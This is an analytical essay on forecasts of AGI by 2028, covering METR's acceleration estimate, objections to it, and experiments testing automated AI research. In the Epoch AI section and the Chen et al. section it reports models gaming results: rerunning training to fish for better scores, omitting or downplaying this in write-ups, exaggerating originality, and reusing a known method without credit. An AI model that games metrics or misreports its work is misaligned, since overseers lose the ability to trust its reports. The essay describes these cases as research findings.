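| Extend the growth in how much uplift each index point adds | July or December 2027 |
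| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the main model in which AI's contribution reaches 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first method doesn't require further acceleration. If progress continued at twice its old rate, the 25 months to the end of 2028 would yield as much progress as about 50 months at the old rate. If the true rate is only 1.3 times the old one, the equivalent is about 32 months.

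The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because they rely heavily on data from one company, much of it about a single year. A mistake in METR's estimate would affect several of them at once. The method based on staff reports gives the latest date, even though staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. However, Lifland and colleagues think using an exponential for this method may be too cautious.

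The last row comes from the group's full model, which simulates how AI research speeds up as AI automates more of it. The forecasters ran it many times under different assumptions and kept the runs that matched METR's estimate. Runs in which AI's contribution reaches 1.7 by November usually have AI that already matches a median researcher's research taste, and progress then accelerates further. Also requiring a contribution of 1.2 in May pushes the date later, because it removes many of the runs in which AI's contribution was growing fastest.

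February 2027 is hard to believe, given that in October AI could not make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. The filter also takes METR's uncertain estimate as given. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to report a doubling if AI's contribution had reached 1.7 as if it had not. A forecaster who initially gave a 4% probability to its having reached 1.7 should then raise that to about 29%, and still think METR had probably overestimated AI's contribution. Lifland and colleagues instead conclude that their model was wrong, which is a reasonable response to a surprising measurement. But they have not established why it was wrong, and that is a reason to put less weight on its new dates.

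METR's report influenced their overall forecasts most, but they also drew on other evidence. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now think that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. TED-AI would also count as AGI, so on the same assumption they must put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at least as high.

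In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030, and Halstead's was January 2029. They now expect SAR, which is harder to achieve than an automated coder, at least a year before those dates. Greenblatt was also surprised, because he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz points out, though, that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, already included an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

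### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely accepted METR's findings, then argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people had changed their forecasts too quickly. He points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which does not show that automated research will lead to AI that is better than experts at everything else.

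He also thinks the labour uplift that staff report is implausibly high. His explainer had used a sevenfold uplift, well below the 12 in the Slack polls. He uses a model by Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Making every researcher seven times as fast would then make software progress about 2.9 times as fast. Anthropic would have to lose 91% of its experiment compute to cancel out that gain. If being seven times as fast is worth having 49 times as many people, Anthropic should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI models. Tadepalli suspects Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

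When OpenAI surveyed its researchers, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, according to Tadepalli. Under the same assumptions, each answer implies a labour uplift of about 1.3. That would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, although Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

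OpenAI's question covers only part of AI's contribution, because it compares the latest models with GPT-5.2 and not with working without AI. If GPT-5.2 had already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the full uplift would be about 2, still far below 7 or 12. The trades are also hypothetical, and a researcher may find it as hard to imagine losing 40% of the team as to estimate an uplift directly. But to answer, researchers have to consider what else they would need to get the same work done, which they don't have to do in an emoji poll. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple also inflates the answers, since someone who claims to be 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim a gain of 1,100%.

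METR's estimate of the pace of progress comes mainly from test scores and internal data, so doubts about the polls don't undermine it. But those doubts make it harder to explain the pace by labour alone. Either researchers are getting much more help than OpenAI's answers suggest, or something else has contributed more than METR thinks.

Google DeepMind's recovery is weaker evidence against a large speed-up. Six months ago its best public model was far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Gemini 4 has since closed most of the gap. Tadepalli asks how DeepMind could have caught up if better internal models gave its rivals a decisive advantage. He adds that DeepMind's own results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. But a company can also catch up with more chips, better data or a successful training run, and the gap between unreleased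 models may be wider than the gap between public ones. The recovery suggests that faster research has not yet given one company an unbeatable lead, but it is little evidence about whether AI is speeding up research at all three.

Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use for experiments. He thinks faster growth in experiment compute is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers can test more ideas should give them more chips to do it. Cotra's calculation, like Tadepalli's own earlier one, assumed that experiment compute had stayed on trend.

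If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the trend would predict, software progress would be 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, even if nobody worked any faster. If software accounts for about two thirds of overall progress, the overall pace would rise by a factor of 1.24, the figure Tadepalli gives.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% if Anthropic increased research compute in proportion to AI's uplift. This roughly follows from the formula, in which labour accounts for 55% of the gain in software progress, on a logarithmic scale, if labour and compute grow by the same factor. Labour's share would be 44% if another fifth of the acceleration had unrelated causes, as METR guesses. On the same scale, less than half of a doubling is a factor below 1.41,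 instead of the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. That would still be more than Greenblatt had expected for the year.

METR may have taken some of this into account, because it saw estimates of algorithmic progress and data on how Anthropic divides its training compute, neither of which Tadepalli saw. If Anthropic increased its compute because AI had improved its researchers' work, whether AI "caused" the increase is also partly a matter of definition.

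The distinction still matters for how long the acceleration can last. Better AI could keep making researchers faster, but a company can move chips from other uses to experiments only until those uses have none to spare. After that, research compute can grow only as fast as the company's total supply. If extra chips account for half of the recent speed-up, simple extrapolations that predict SAR in 2027 probably put it too early, even if METR measured the speed-up correctly. Anthropic could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing how much its experiment compute has grown since October 2025.

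## Whether AI can find the missing algorithms itself

Even if today's models lack an essential algorithm, automated researchers might find it much sooner than people would. So far, AI has sped up research mostly by helping people. A forecast of AGI by the end of 2028 that relies on automated research therefore depends on whether AI can also make discoveries alone.

*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" on schedule in September and aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI doesn't reach that goal until March 2028, its automated researchers will have nine months of the two-year window left to find any missing algorithms and train a model with them.

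### Patel's argument

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

Patel's argument starts with mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problem from a high-school competition. Two years later an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel attributes much of this success to persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

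He thinks AI research rewards those strengths even more than mathematics does. Mathematicians mainly want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants a method that trains better models, even if nobody can explain it. Trying thousands of training methods could therefore be very valuable, whereas working through thousands of random conjectures would add little to mathematics. His main example is the transformer, whose inventors combined parts that other researchers already had.

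An automated researcher also needs to know whether an idea has worked. For pretraining, it can measure a model's error on text the model has never seen. For abilities that today's models lack, Patel suggests measuring how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or checking whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. These measures would work for any kind of network, including one nobody has invented yet.

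Finally, Patel argues that learning methods carry over between tasks, as the one behind reasoning models did. If AI finds a better learning method by optimizing for a few narrow measures, that method could likewise improve models at almost everything. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so he is predicting roughly a sixfold acceleration, compared with the twofold acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic.

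Patel still thinks models lack basic learning abilities, so his forecast requires automated researchers to discover something people have not. Tuning existing methods extremely well might not be enough.

### Reinventing a human method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test directly whether AI can discover algorithms. For the test, Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

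Epoch AI scored each method by the share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method that it achieved. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would get 15%. Sol's method got 35% on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and Sol seemed to have achieved this by copying older techniques it had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

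The models' write-ups made these results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out. Both write-ups also exaggerated how original the methods were. A company that used these models as researchers would have to check all their work, which would use up much of the time it hoped to save.

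Newer models did better, but their scores are harder to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning the method in its write-up, so its score is weak evidence of whether it could have invented the method. The Fable models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 could not match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

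The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because SDPO is a human success and most human research projects don't succeed. A typical team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have found nothing. Epoch AI has tested only one invention so far. But a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has to outperform the best human teams, and these models were clearly far from that.

The AI company Prime Intellect ran another experiment in which agents without internet access tried to speed up model training. None found a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled techniques in published papers. This is consistent with Patel's view that combining known ideas can achieve a lot, but it is some evidence against expecting AI to find the kind of new learning principle that Sutskever and Byrnes think is missing.

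### Research without a score

Many research projects have no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the character of the data going into a certain kind of model. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, and further credit for GPUs.

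The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired GPU servers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The researchers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The two agents started with ideas much like the authors' early ones, but abandoned them after small, unconvincing tests. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither tried a fundamentally different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

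Kirgis and colleagues then gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The model failed in similar ways, but it used up the $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, a bias they disclose. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. Still, neither paper was close to acceptance, and the reviewers mainly criticized basic choices of data and experiments.

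The AI reviewer noticed many of the same faults as the human reviewers. If AI can reliably recognise good research, companies could use its verdicts as a reward for training automated researchers. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish that it can, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have looked just as accurate on these two.

### Research with a clear target

AI does much better when people have already defined what counts as success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents running on Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and send the trained model to a separate program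 for scoring. The agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions.

On each of three to five benchmarks, the program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined these fractions using a geometric mean, which falls below the ordinary average when results are uneven, so an agent gained little by exploiting one benchmark. A method that closed 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and 2% on a third would have an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 17%.

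The agents reduced all ten faults, including on benchmarks they did not know about. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

This comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the one with the highest score. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of three points, the best would look about eight points better than it was. But such luck can't explain why the improvements also appeared in separate behavioural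 tests and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

Most of the methods were variations on published work. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This experiment strongly supports Patel's claim that persistence pays off in AI research, but it provides little evidence that AI can find a new way of learning.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's score on these faults to 65%. Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full training. A weaker model can therefore help improve a stronger one, at least when it has a clear target.

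### Choosing what to try

Tests of research taste give very different results depending on when the model has to choose and who decides whether it was right.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences, and estimated that another researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, or on about 55 pairs. Random guessing would match 46 on average and at least 55 about 4% of the time, so with several models in the test, the best score could be partly luck. Fable 5 agreed more often, 69% of the time, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions.

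*IdeaTaste* (2026) has models read a field's research up to the end of 2025 and propose what to do next, then compares their proposals with the papers that people in the field published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models fell well short of those papers. They were better at finding the general directions that people pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches.

Both tests score models on their agreement with human researchers, so a model with better taste than those researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. In 2016, for example, many experts might have thought the transformer was a poor proposal.

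*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring results. On eight AI research tasks, a model designed experiments and a separate agent wrote the code. The model saw the outcome of each experiment before designing the next, with a limit of 40 hours on one GPU. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard. A model that needed ten GPU-hours to reach a score that took the expert 20 was counted as twice as efficient.

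Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. If both trends continued from late September 2026, when Opus 5.5 came out, to the end of 2028, efficiency would rise about 500-fold, but final results would be only 3.6 times as good. For finding a missing algorithm, how far a model gets probably matters more than how quickly it reaches a result that experts can already achieve.

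Jaffe and Sherburn also put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, just inside the two-year window. They call the substitution naive, and they chose tasks for their quick, clear feedback.

Models therefore seem good at choosing the next experiment when they can learn from the last one, and worse at choosing a project before there are any results. Some of the difference may be because Opus 5.5 is newer than the models Baig and colleagues tested. Companies may also be able to train models to make these choices better. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) trained a model to recognise which of two directions in a long task would work out better, and the model's advice raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%.

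### Wu on defining the measure

Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, said that he had skipped the hard part, which is defining a measure before a model can improve it. Wu thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning vague ideas into measures that a model can't exploit. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as error on unseen text and the speed of learning an unfamiliar game.

Each of those measures is imperfect. A model can get better at predicting text without getting better at learning a job. Learning a new game is closer to the missing ability, but Astra first did well at *Earthborne Rangers* by finding one overpowered card. An automated researcher that tried thousands of methods would find many such shortcuts.

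Chen and colleagues found that their agents' improvement carried over to other tests when they trained against several benchmarks, but not when they trained against only one. Reviewers found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, mostly reruns in the hope of a lucky score, but none of the methods in the main results came from cheating. Careful design can therefore keep a measure useful. But people chose the faults and built the tests, and Wu doubts that AI can do that part of the job.

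Wu also thought Patel was too quick to assume AI would produce the necessary data. Patel replied that better pretraining data has come mainly from better filtering and synthetic text, and that machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields. That is true of pretraining, but companies also buy practice tasks from outside suppliers for reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, says several of these suppliers have passed $100 million in revenue, even though much of what they sell is poor. If AI researchers could easily make good practice tasks for every field, companies would have less reason to buy bad ones.

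### Lambert on engineering and ideas

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, agrees with much of Patel's forecast. He expects AI to be superhuman at programming large clusters of GPUs within a few years. He also thinks it reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research in two to three years, at least the work of choosing data and network designs for today's kind of model. But he thinks this will make models cheaper and experiments easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

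The experiments fit his view so far. Agents did the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues and tuned methods successfully for Chen and colleagues, but no agent produced a method as good as SDPO. The 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 survey describes another case of successful tuning, in which an agent from the startup Weco spent eight days rewriting a second agent's code. The new version beat one that engineers had spent two years improving.

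Making experiments easier to run could still lead to new ideas indirectly. If people already have a good idea for continual learning but lack the time to make it work at scale, superhuman engineers could do that for them. Lambert himself says that good ideas will become more valuable as engineering gets easier. His objection is much weaker if the missing idea has already been published but not properly tested than if nobody has thought of it yet.

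Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten, raised a related doubt in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026). He wondered how much better a learner could be than a transformer trained with reinforcement learning. If automated researchers only refine that method, they could run into its limits even with millions of copies. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed out in the same debate that the weakest skill often limits progress. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive if its judgement is poor.

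### Testing ideas at full scale

Even excellent automated researchers would need chips for large experiments, because many methods that work in small models fail in bigger ones.

How long those trials take depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. Suppose automated researchers have 50 promising ideas and need 10,000 chips for a week to test each one, for a total of 84 million chip-hours. A tenth of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, or about 170,000 H100 chips, could finish the tests in three weeks. If each idea instead needs 100,000 chips for a month, the same share of OpenAI's chips would take more than two years.

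A model that chose experiments better would need to run fewer of them. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, as Cotra assumes, choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently would make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast. But Jaffe and Sherburn measured the 2.3-fold gain on experiments small enough for one GPU. Nobody has shown that a model can tell from experiments that small which ideas will still work on 100,000 chips.

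More chips also can't completely replace time. If researchers need the result of one month-long run before they can design the next, they can fit only nine runs between March and December 2028. Limits on compute therefore don't rule out a discovery in the window, but they make researchers much less likely to find an algorithm that shows its value only in very large models.

### From a superhuman researcher to general expertise

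A company that built a SAR in 2027 would still have to get from there to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the milestone closest to AGI. Tadepalli points out that the AI Futures Project's model treats this step as one more milestone in AI research. People who expect AGI later often dispute that, because they think the obstacle is a lack of data from other fields, which no amount of AI research can supply. Tadepalli finds it generally plausible that tasks without clear feedback would hold AI back, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position. He is more confident that evidence of faster AI research, such as METR's, can't settle the dispute.

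A lack of data is an obstacle only if AI needs more of it than people do. A barrister becomes an expert after perhaps a few hundred cases, often without learning whether a different argument would have won. If a SAR found a way for models to learn as efficiently as people, the models could become experts from the same cases. If it only made today's methods cheaper, as Lambert expects, companies would still need thousands of practice tasks and a reliable grader for each profession.

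Many copies of a model can also gain experience at once. A thousand copies that each worked for three months would together gain 250 years of experience. That would help with skills such as editing or bookkeeping, where the result of a decision is soon visible. It would help much less with designing buildings or making long-term investments, where the consequences take years to appear, although the AI could study records of past decisions, as human experts do.

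Beren Millidge, who also took part in the September debate, described how the step could fail. AI might become extremely good at the tasks people put into benchmarks and practice environments but still perform disappointingly on others. He thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some skills that carry over to other tasks.

For Patel's route to produce AGI by the end of 2028, a SAR has to arrive early enough, and at least one good measure has to capture the missing ability. The solution also has to work at scale after fairly few large experiments, and the resulting models must then learn professions for which nobody has built a grader. If each of these four conditions has a 70% chance, given that the ones before it hold, the route has a 24% chance of success. At 90% each, the chance is 66%. If an algorithm is missing, the total chance of AGI by then is higher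 than the chance for this route, because people might find the algorithm first.

The sceptics would be right about this route if any one of the conditions failed, even if AI research turned out to be easy to automate. For example, a SAR could arrive in 2027 and produce much cheaper models that are superhuman at mathematics, programming and AI research but still need specially prepared data for every other profession.

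A company could test the last step before automating every profession by training a new model with a learning method that AI had developed using only games, mathematics and code. The model would then learn an unfamiliar job, such as handling insurance claims, from the same training material and feedback that a new employee gets. If it learned about as quickly as the employee, a shortage of data in other fields would no longer be a good reason to expect a long delay between SAR and TED-AI. If it needed thousands of graded practice claims, Tadepalli's doubt would look justified.
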